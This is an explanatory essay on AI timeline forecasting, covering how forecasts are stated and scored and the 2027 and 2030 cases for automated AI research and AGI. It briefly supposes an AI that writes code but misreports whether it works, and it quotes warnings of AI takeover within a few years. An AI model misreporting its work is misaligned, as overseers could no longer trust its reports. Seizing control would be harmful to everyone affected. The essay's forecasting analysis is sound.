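# Forecasting AI capabilities for 2027 to 2030, and what a near-term timeline commits a forecaster to

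## What a dated AI forecast states

AI forecasters estimate when artificial intelligence will reach particular levels of capability. Some expect AI that can replace the best AI researchers in 2027, some expect human-level AI around 2030, and some think it is decades away. People often shorten these views to a phrase with a year, such as "AGI by 2030". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which loosely means AI about as capable as people at most cognitive work.

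"AGI by 2030" is hard to check because a grader would first have to settle what its author meant. A forecast of a test score is easier to grade. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of AI development written by a small group of forecasters, included one in April 2025. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model has to fix real bugs in published software, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the best score was actually 74.5%, so the forecast was 10.5 percentage points too high.

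### The parts of a usable forecast

A forecast that other people can check has a milestone, a date, a probability, conditions and a resolution rule.

The milestone is the capability or event whose arrival the forecaster is dating. If it is vague, two people can name very different years and both be right. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give the example of a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045. The researcher means the day a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it. The economist means the day its effects show up in the job market, which can come much later. American factories began adopting electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, though software spreads faster. Wording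 alone can move a date just as far. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists other things that people's "timelines" may refer to, including the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and the death of everyone.

An AI forecast can be proved wrong only if it includes a date. AI Futures Project has consistently held that AGI will eventually be built and might be built soon, and no observation in any particular year could count against that. The roboticist Hans Moravec took more of a risk in 1988 by predicting AGI for 2010, and when he changed the year to 2040 in 1999, the revision was obvious. Even a forecast that names a year can be imprecise. When Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project reconstructed old forecasts for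 *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, he had to treat "2030" as the middle of 2030 because he had no record of which part of the year the forecaster meant. A difference of six months hardly matters for a forecast of 2060, but it matters a good deal for a forecast of next year.

A year given without a probability could be the date with even odds, the most likely year, or the earliest year the forecaster takes seriously. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding at a leading company by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. A journalist could accurately quote any of these dates, though the first and last are more than 57 years apart. Probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave very different answers when they were given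 a year and asked for a probability than when they were given a probability and asked for a year.

A forecast's conditions are the forecaster's assumptions about the time before the forecast date. For near dates, the most important is the no-slowdown condition, the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's forecasters admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had been unclear about this condition. Their supplementary notes implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some of the forecasters were assuming there would be none. Their forecasts now describe a world in which AI advances as fast as is technically feasible.

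A forecast that assumes no slowdown in AI development can differ greatly from one that allows for a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by 2029 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 40%. The overall probability is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 40%. The forecaster could honestly report either 60% or 40% from the same beliefs, but if a slowdown does happen, the 60% forecast can't be tested.

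A resolution rule specifies the test that decides whether the milestone has been reached, and who applies it. Without one, believers and sceptics can look at the same AI system in 2030 and both claim to have been right. Metaculus, a website where the public submits probabilities, has to write such a rule for every question. Sarma and colleagues point out that a verifiable rule narrows the milestone, which makes it easier to reach. Metaculus's median for AGI stood at about 2033 in early 2026, fourteen years before the survey's 2047. Some of that gap is a difference of opinion and some reflects AI progress after 2023, but some probably comes from the rule.

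### The milestones

AI Futures Project has defined its milestones more exactly than most forecasters. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder (AC) milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all of its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. So a company can reach the milestone while it still employs engineers and values their work. AC replaced the "superhuman coder", an older and somewhat more demanding milestone.

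A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is a harder milestone to reach than AC. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly at the point where a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. SAR differs from AC mostly in requiring "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results, which an AI could lack even if it wrote flawless code.

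Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work, not only in AI research. AI Futures Project sets the threshold for a higher level, artificial superintelligence (ASI), at the point where AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

AGI has no fixed meaning. Sarma and colleagues at RAND list eight definitions of AGI or closely related ideas, and use the term for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. AI Futures Project uses it to mean TED-AI. An AI that matched the typical accountant, lawyer and programmer could be AGI by RAND's definition but fall well short of AI Futures Project's.

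These medians from three successive forecasts by Lifland show how much the choice matters. The last TED-AI date is calculated from his statement that it had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| Forecast made | Full automation of coding | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2030 (superhuman coder) | 2031 |
| January 2026 | early 2032 (AC) | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2030 (AC) | about mid-2033 |

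In January 2026 Lifland could have answered "when?" with 2032 or with 2035 and been consistent. The distance between the columns is a forecast too, about how quickly AI goes from writing all the code to matching experts everywhere, and it grew from one year to about three between April 2025 and January 2026. So his coding date slipped by about two years over those months while his TED-AI date slipped by about four. (He has since moved to much nearer dates, in November 2026.)

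### The measures

Forecasters predict milestones by extrapolating from things they can measure now, such as a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times people on a set of mostly software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter, because models fail more often on longer tasks. Forecasters have to judge for themselves which horizon amounts to an Automated Coder. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project, cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one in early 2026, after an impressive new model came out, which was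 one reason his forecast date for the Automated Coder moved closer.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI, the research group behind it, estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare two models even if they haven't been run on all the same tests. The index's zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In AI Futures Project's model, every tenfold increase in training compute (the computation used to make a model) adds the same number of points, and better algorithms add further points. Anthropic keeps an internal version, AECI. A forecaster who extrapolates either index still has to decide what an AI with a given score could do.

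Uplift is how many times as productive workers are with AI as without it. At an uplift of 2, engineers finish in one week what would otherwise take them two. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so AI Futures Project extrapolates uplift minus one. By that measure, going from 1.5 to 2 doubles the benefit, though it raises total output by only a third. Uplift is more closely related to the AC milestone than time horizon is, but it is harder to measure, and some estimates come from asking employees how much AI helps them.

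Research speed-up is how many times faster AI capabilities improve because AI helps with the research. It is usually smaller than uplift, because people's work is only part of what research takes. If a project takes five weeks of human work and five weeks of waiting for experiments to run, doubling the workers' productivity cuts the total from ten weeks to seven and a half, a speed-up of 1.33. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power, and its "AI R&D progress multiplier" covers only the algorithms. If algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast and computing power grows as before, overall progress is only about 1.25 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues therefore treat a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress as a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

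### Median and mode

The median of a forecast is the date with even odds on either side, and the mode is the most likely date. For AI milestones, the median tends to be later than the mode, because a milestone cannot arrive in the past but might take many decades. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% over later years. The mode is 2027 and the median falls in 2029. The forecaster also gives an 80% chance that the milestone will not arrive in 2027.

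The year in the title of *AI 2027* was Kokotajlo's mode, the year he considered most likely. It was also his median when work on the scenario began in early 2024, but by publication in April 2025 his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Co-author Scott Alexander wrote in the launch post, *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, that the team kept the year because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and "would be annoying to change".

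Much of the press treated 2027 as a firm prediction. When AI Futures Project published later dates, Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* described Kokotajlo as having "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) put "that prophesied AGI moment" one year away. The group objected that it had never been confident in 2027, and that several newspapers had compared its old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI did move later, from 2028 to December 2030 in nine months, but counting from the title year makes the delay look a year longer.

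The forecasters were partly responsible for the confusion. They concede that they did not report their old medians prominently, and their note explaining that 2027 was a mode dates only from November 2025. The scenario also describes AI's rise during 2027, from nearly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans, as "roughly our median guess". That seems to refer to the speed of the change, but a reader could easily take it to mean the date. In the comments under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, one of the forecasters reported that they had written to each of the publications and that the only one to reply denied any error.

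A forecast's modal year can change even when the underlying probabilities shift only slightly. According to a reader's comment on AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo's modal year moved from 2027 to 2028 while his probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027 fell only from 25% to 23%.

A scenario made entirely of probable steps can be too uneventful, a related difficulty that Lifland described on a podcast, AXRP's *50* (2026). If some wild event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the likeliest course for the month will never include one, even though the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%.

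### How to score a probability

Once the date has passed, a probability forecast can be scored against the outcome. The best-known scoring rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it does not. A 2% forecast scores 0.96 if the event happens and 0.0004 if it does not. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% probability always scores 0.25.

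Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. A forecaster who believes 60% and reports 60% can expect an average score of 0.24. Reporting 90% to sound decisive worsens the expected score to 0.33, and any other departure from the true belief also worsens it. Squaring also penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the event happens, the 2% forecast scores worse than the 60% forecast by 0.80; if it does not, the 2% forecast scores better by only 0.36. The 2% forecast therefore has the better expected score only if the true chance is below 31%, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

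The SWE-bench prediction has no Brier score because it is a number without a probability. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead graded the scenario by comparing how fast each quantity moved with the pace they had predicted. That works for trends, but it cannot show whether the forecasters had the right level of confidence.

Measuring a forecaster's skill takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues note that the field has too few. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance will still fail to happen about four times in ten, so one result is weak evidence of skill. Forecasting whether the same milestone will be reached by the end of 2027, 2028 and 2029 produces three scores but much less than three times the evidence, because reaching it in 2027 would settle all three forecasts.

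## The case for automated AI researchers in 2027

AI Futures Project has argued in detail for a date in 2027. In its November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will likely arrive that year, and they give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts are conditional on no slowdown, although the forecasters want a slowdown and think a pause is extremely urgent if SAR is this close.

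The two forecasts leave little time between the milestones. Suppose one author gives a 70% chance of SAR in 2027 and a 50% chance of TED-AI before 2028. An AI that matches top experts at virtually everything would also be a top AI researcher, so nearly all the scenarios counted in the 50% are also counted in the 70%. This implies about a 71% chance (50/70) that TED-AI arrives by the end of 2027 if SAR arrives that year.

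The argument depends on a feedback loop in which AI helps people do AI research, the research produces better AI, and the better AI helps more. To get a date from this, a forecaster has to estimate how much AI helps now, how quickly that help is growing, and how much would be enough to automate the research.

### The AI Futures Model

The group's main tool is the AI Futures Model, which it released in December 2025. The model tracks "effective compute", the computation used to train the leading AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. As effective compute rises, AI does more of the coding at the leading company and develops better research taste. Both changes speed up the search for better algorithms, which raises effective compute further.

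The model also needs an estimate of how much effective compute it would take to build an Automated Coder (AC). AI Futures Project first based this estimate on time horizons, but in August 2026 it described two large weaknesses in that method. First, nobody knows what time horizon an AC would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Second, people disagree about how sharply the growth of time horizons will accelerate as effective compute rises, and their answers can lead to vastly different dates.

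The group therefore added two other methods, one based on coding uplift and the other on company revenue. Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model combines the results. Uplift gets the most weight because the forecasters have a better idea of what uplift an AC would provide than of its time horizon or its maker's revenue.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

A simplified version of the uplift method has three inputs: how much AI speeds up coding today (the uplift), how fast that uplift is growing, and how large it would be at AC. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, with uplift minus one doubling every 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at AC.

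With these inputs, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) doublings, or about 4.25. At 5 months per doubling, that takes about 21 months, from mid-August 2026 to May 2028.

Kokotajlo's starting uplift of 2 is a judgment based on conflicting evidence. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic employees was 4. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for AI research as a whole, and Kokotajlo presumed that the uplift for coding alone would be higher.

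The doubling time comes from two Anthropic surveys, with adjustments. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. But the second survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend. The group worked out when Anthropic would have released a model that good had it stayed on trend. Spreading the same growth over this longer period gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened it to 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the subjective impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

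Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo replies that a constant bias would not change the growth rate. If employees in both surveys reported three times the true benefit, the benefit would still have grown twelvefold. This assumes that the surveys are comparable, but they differ in at least one way. According to a note in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the 1.25 is a median from a group selected for heavy use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean.

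The uplift of 20 at AC is also a guess. The full model's median is 32, but the forecasters expect the true figure to be a little lower because the model leaves out the use of AI for coding tasks where AI is less efficient than people.

The table shows how the date changes with the inputs, counting from mid-August 2026. The last row is a hypothetical case.

| Inputs | Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Doublings needed | AC arrives |
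|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 2 | 5 months | 20 | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| Anthropic surveys, trend-adjusted | 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 2.66 | May 2027 |
| The full model's uplift at AC | 2 | 5 months | 32 | 4.95 | September 2028 |
| Top of METR's range for uplift now | 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 6.57 | May 2029 |
| Growth half as fast | 2 | 10 months | 20 | 4.25 | March 2030 |

The doubling time matters most, because the time until AC is proportional to it. Raising the uplift at AC from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. Even if today's uplift is only 1.2, AC arrives just a year later than on Kokotajlo's estimate. So a sceptic who thinks Anthropic's employees are exaggerating has to show that the benefit is both small and growing slowly.

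In the full model, uplift grows faster as AC approaches. This could happen because the coding that people still have to do limits how fast the work can go. If they do a tenth of it at their old speed, the work can go at most ten times as fast, and if they do only a twentieth, the limit rises to twenty times. The last few tasks that AI takes over therefore raise that limit far more than the first few. The model also assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, which the forecasters find more realistic than assuming that people will always do some tasks better.

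Kokotajlo's overall median for AC in August was November 2027, six months earlier than the simplified calculation gave. He had set it one month earlier than the full model's date, so the model must have given about December 2027.

### The revenue method

The revenue method starts from the relationship between AI capabilities and the leading AI developer's revenue. So far, that developer's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In August, the index was rising by about 15 points a year, which would mean tenfold revenue growth every year. Anthropic had grown that fast for several years, but the forecasters expected it to slow soon, so they used a median growth rate of five to seven times a year. They then guessed how much a company would be earning when it had just reached AC.

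Revenue is easy to measure, but besides capabilities, it depends on how much of a company's computing power serves customers and on its profit margins. The forecasters made rough allowances for these two factors when they chose their inputs.

Kokotajlo was struck that time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same AC date, and this made him somewhat more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three methods use the same model of effective compute growth and one person chose the inputs for all of them. The forecasters admit that they may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results beforehand, but Lifland had seen the output of the simplified uplift model before setting his uplift estimates.

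### The November 2026 update

The November forecasts rely most on METR's study of Anthropic, which estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this a research speed-up by a factor of about 1.7.

Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive, gave under a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to the blog thezvi. However, METR's estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3. If AI were responsible for 80% of that, the research speed-up would be about 1.2, within Greenblatt's range.

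The authors then estimated the date of SAR in several ways.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| The AI Futures Model, filtered to match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Automation levels at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | sometime in 2027 |
| Self-reported labor uplift, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |

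The research-taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It assumes that AI's research taste will keep improving at the recent rate, with no further acceleration as AI automates more of the research. Even without that acceleration, the method gives a date of July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs.

Extrapolating labor uplift gives the latest date, mid-2028. The method resembles the simplified August calculation, but the target is SAR instead of AC. The authors think the date could be too early, because employees may be overreporting uplift, or too late, because uplift may grow faster than exponentially and the method leaves out the effect of further automation.

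The automation-level method extends the trends in a graph from Anthropic, which shows what share of the company's research and development tasks had reached each level of automation over time. This gives SAR in late 2027. The writer Benjamin Todd also extrapolated Anthropic's internal data. thezvi quotes his projection that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of the year.

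Another method compares uplift with ECI. Each additional ECI point appears to have multiplied uplift by a larger factor recently than before, and the method extends the growth of that factor in a straight line. If the employees' reports of their uplift are accurate, SAR arrives in December 2027. If AI was not meaningfully speeding up research a year ago, the whole speed-up has happened since then, so the trend is steeper and SAR arrives in July.

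Tom Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year, which would put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027. The model assumes a "software-only singularity", in which AI can keep improving its own software at an accelerating rate without much more hardware. Its prediction is weak evidence for anyone who doubts that this is possible.

The earliest date comes from the filtered AI Futures Model. This version leaves the model unchanged but discards every simulated future that does not match METR's estimate of the speed-up. In the remaining futures, the median date for SAR is February 2027. In the median case, AI has the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026, and further automation keeps accelerating its progress.

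This date warrants caution because the filter keeps only futures to which the model had assigned very low probability. If the model misrepresents why research sped up, its predictions of what follows in those futures may also be wrong. The date also shifts with a little more data. Requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 as well as 1.7 in November moved SAR later, because the remaining futures had slower growth.

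Most of these methods use data from one company, Anthropic, and several depend on its employees' reports about their own work. If Anthropic's figures are misleading, many of the dates will be wrong for the same reason.

The evidence for TED-AI is thinner. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect TED-AI much later often accept that AI research may soon be automated, but think progress elsewhere will be slowed by other needs, such as collecting data in fields outside AI. The AI Futures Model treats TED-AI as one more product of AI research, and METR's findings can't show whether that is right.

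### How the dates have moved

In the December 2025 model, coding is fully automated three to five years later than in the model behind *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project said this was largely because it had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before then. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding was late 2029 at the time.

By April 2026 the forecast was mid-2028. AI Futures Project had added new models to its data and concluded that time horizons were doubling faster than it had thought. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They also noted that Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

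In August the group reported that its forecasts had hardly changed, but Kokotajlo's median had moved by roughly another seven months, to November 2027. Lifland's median was January 2030, and their colleague Brendan Halstead's was January 2029. The forecasters differed most about how late AC might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of AC by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance of AC by October 2070.

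A reader commenting on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* asked why Kokotajlo and Lifland were not converging as Kokotajlo's dates drew near. Lifland called this "somewhat concerning". Three months later they largely agreed, with both expecting SAR in 2027. Zvi reports that Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of SAR before 2029, and that Lifland's median had been about 2030. AC is an easier milestone than SAR, so their AC dates must have moved closer too.

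METR's estimate bears directly on the assumption that pushed the dates back in December 2025. It also reversed a more recent judgment. In August the group thought AI's contribution to research was further behind the *AI 2027* scenario than most other things it tracked, but in November it put the research speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Much of that change came from a new measurement, so the forecasts depend heavily on whether the measurement is right.

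### The authors' doubts

Lifland has learned from experience to distrust his own models. The model behind *AI 2027* gave December 2028 as the date for a superhuman coder, but he chose a median of 2030 to allow for mistakes he had not noticed, and by August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He made a smaller allowance for the new model because the group had tested it more thoroughly. The new model also assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms, and he guessed that modeling data properly would make the dates a little later.

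Halstead thought that AI's judgment and reliability might be the obstacle to AC. A company would still need its engineers if its AI wrote excellent code but misreported whether the code worked. If those qualities improve more slowly than technical skill, uplift could grow more slowly. Halstead lowered the model's probability of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

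Some of the group's doubts about the model are reasons to expect faster progress. Halstead expected more investment in AI than the model's inputs assumed. He also cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research, a new organization, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

The November authors published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warn that their modeling may contain errors, though they think it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions. They looked for the reason their model had failed to predict the speed-up but found no firm answer. That is a serious gap, since a forecaster who doesn't know why research accelerated can't be sure that it will keep accelerating.

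### Others with near dates

Zvi puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it had appeared by the end of 2028. He also thinks people who changed their minds because of METR's study should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing rapid internal progress.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback and a member of OpenAI's board, has warned of danger on a similar timeline. Forbes Australia reported that at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him the same month, speaking personally, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that a disaster kills very large numbers of people, or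 someone overthrows the government, in six months.

Christiano's claim is about what AI might do, while AI Futures Project's is about what AI will be able to do. If a company built a SAR in 2027 and kept it under control, AI Futures Project would be right and there would be no takeover. A disaster could also involve AI that falls short of SAR. The three-year warning implies a substantial chance of very powerful AI by late 2029, but it is compatible with SAR arriving in 2028 or 2029.

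It is also harder to score because "high risk" is not a number. Mother Jones describes the six-month warning as an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

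## The case for human-level AI around 2030

The case for human-level AI around 2030 assumes that computing power, investment and research effort will keep growing at about their recent pace for a few more years, and that AI will keep improving in response. Unlike forecasts of automated AI researchers in 2027, it doesn't depend on AI speeding up AI research, though that would bring the date forward.

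Benjamin Todd made this case in March 2025 in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, written for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, and updated it in October 2026. He defines AGI as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. This is close to AI Futures Project's TED-AI, although some of his extrapolations only go as far as AI that can do most remote work. He thinks putting the chance of AGI before 2030 below 10% is clearly overconfident, and he puts the chance by 2035 above 50%.

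### Four drivers of progress

Todd attributes recent progress to pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and agent scaffolding.

In pretraining, developers feed large amounts of text through a neural network and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the text better. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study by Epoch AI, found that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given performance about threefold a year, by Todd's figures. Together, these give twelvefold annual growth in effective compute. Over five years, that compounds to a factor of about 250,000, so by around 2028 a company could train a model as far beyond GPT-4 in effective compute as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. GPT-2 could barely stay on topic for two paragraphs, while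 GPT-4 beat most high-school students on college entrance exams.

In reinforcement learning, developers give a pretrained model problems with checkable answers, have it write out its reasoning, and adjust it towards the reasoning that led to correct answers. OpenAI did this with the base model of GPT-4o in 2024 to produce o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, o1 answered 70% correctly, about as many as people with PhDs in the relevant field. GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing.

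Reinforcement learning, the second driver, grew quickly because it started small. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on computing for the reinforcement learning of its R1 model, while larger companies could afford billions. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training compute, it can grow no faster than the total, and Todd believes it has reached that point. Epoch AI notes that in early 2025, labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic expected to hit the limits of their computing infrastructure in one or two years.

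Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while it works on an answer. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on coding problems rose steadily as it worked for up to 100 times longer. The OpenAI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, produced over 100 billion tokens (fragments of words). At 300 tokens a minute, Todd's estimate for human thought, a person would need more than 600 years without a break to produce that many.

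Agent scaffolding is software that gives a model memory and tools so it can carry out long tasks. Small gains in reliability at each step make a big difference on these tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step task only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time.

Todd expected all four drivers to keep working until at least 2028. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he reports that they have kept working so far, and that several of his numbers for the end of 2026 were too low. He also expects at least one new driver by 2030 because researchers have recently found one every year or two, though this extrapolates from very few cases.

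### Where the trends lead

To estimate dates, Todd extends the trends in time horizon and revenue. In September 2026 the best models had an 80% time horizon of about three hours, and frontier AI companies were earning about $100 billion a year. He guesses that AI earning $10 trillion a year would be close to doing most remote work.

The table works out when each trend would reach its target. A working month is 167 hours, and two working years are 4,000.

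| Trend | Target | Growth | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon | one working month | doubles every 4 months (pace since 2024) | August 2028 |
| 80% time horizon | two working years | doubles every 4 months | early 2030 |
| 80% time horizon | one working month | doubles every 7 months (pace before 2024) | early 2030 |
| 80% time horizon | two working years | doubles every 7 months | late 2032 |
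| Revenue | $10 trillion | 5.5-fold a year (pace in 2026) | mid-2029 |
| Revenue | $10 trillion | threefold a year | late 2030 |

The dates cluster around 2030, but the targets behind them are rough. Todd calls the $10 trillion target an order-of-magnitude guess. It is just under a tenth of world output, while white-collar workers earn about a quarter of world output. If growth tripled the total each year, a target three times higher or lower would move the date by a year.

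The time horizon targets also fall short of AGI as Todd defines it. He thinks a model able to do yearlong coding tasks could probably manage only days or weeks of messier office work, where goals are unclear and much depends on context. He calls that level of ability close to AGI.

### Why the argument turns on 2030

Nobody knows how much more computing and research human-level AI will take, so it is most likely to arrive while both are growing fastest. A year in which effective compute grows twelvefold covers much more of the remaining distance than a year in which it doubles. Todd expects the fastest growth to end around 2030. The chance of AGI arriving in a given year should therefore peak at about that time and, if it has not arrived, fall afterwards. He puts the "moment of truth" at around 2028 to 2032.

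Chips are the clearest limit. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, used to devote most of its advanced capacity to phones. AI chip production could grow much faster than total chip production by taking over that capacity, but AI now uses about half of TSMC's advanced capacity. After one more doubling, AI chip output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. Those factories need lithography machines from a single supplier, ASML, which might be able to support only 20% more chips a year from 2029. If chips also improve by 30% a year, computing power would grow by about half each year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56), compared with three- to fivefold recently.

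AI companies have also been drawing on other reserves that can be used up only once. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and vast quantities of text were already digitized. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the start of 2022.

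Money, power and people would also run short. Companies are already spending tens of billions of dollars on clusters that could train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute. Scaling up by another factor of 100 would cost trillions. Todd calculates that AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so a further tenfold expansion would need at least 40%. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and the industry would run out of qualified people if it kept growing at that rate. If growth in computing and staff slows dramatically, Todd estimates that two years' worth of progress could take five to seven years.

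*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect time horizons. In its model, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute. If compute growth fell from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, a doubling time of four months would lengthen to almost eleven. If that happened at the start of 2029, AI models would reach two-year tasks in early 2032 instead of early 2030. The model excludes a software-only singularity, which some of the 2027 forecasts rely on. It is also based on the observation that time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, whereas Todd thinks time horizon growth sped up in 2024.

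AI could overcome these limits if it earned enough to pay for many more factories and power stations, or if it took over part of the research. Todd describes this as a race between AI's progress and the bottlenecks.

### How fast the inputs are growing

Growth in chip sales has already slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

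Those figures describe additions to the world's stock of AI computing power. The total tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, but if additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will settle at the same rate. It may be close to that already, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the latest annual growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold. Todd assumes threefold growth. After two years at 2.5-fold, the world would have about 30% less computing power than he assumes, a delay of only about five months.

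Capacity for running AI agents grew faster, increasing 4.6-fold in a year. This helps with test-time compute and with reinforcement learning, which requires models to attempt huge numbers of problems.

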